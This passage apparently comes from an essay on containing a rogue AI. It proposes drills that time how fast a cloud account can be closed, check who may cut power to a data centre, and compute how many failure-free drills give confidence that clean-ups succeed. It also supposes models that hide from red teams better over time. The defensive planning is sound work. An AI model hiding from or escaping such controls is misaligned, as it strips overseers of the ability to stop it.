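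The drill should include people outside the laboratory. Somebody should phone the cloud company on a Sunday night and time how long it takes to close an account, and also check who is allowed to cut the power to a data centre and whether that person will do it based on a phone call alone. Smith and colleagues plan something similar for governments, with new versions of their exercise in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may have a response plan to criticise.

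The laboratory would need to run about 300 drills without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 in 100 clean-ups succeed. It would have to start again whenever a new model was clearly better at hiding than the red team.
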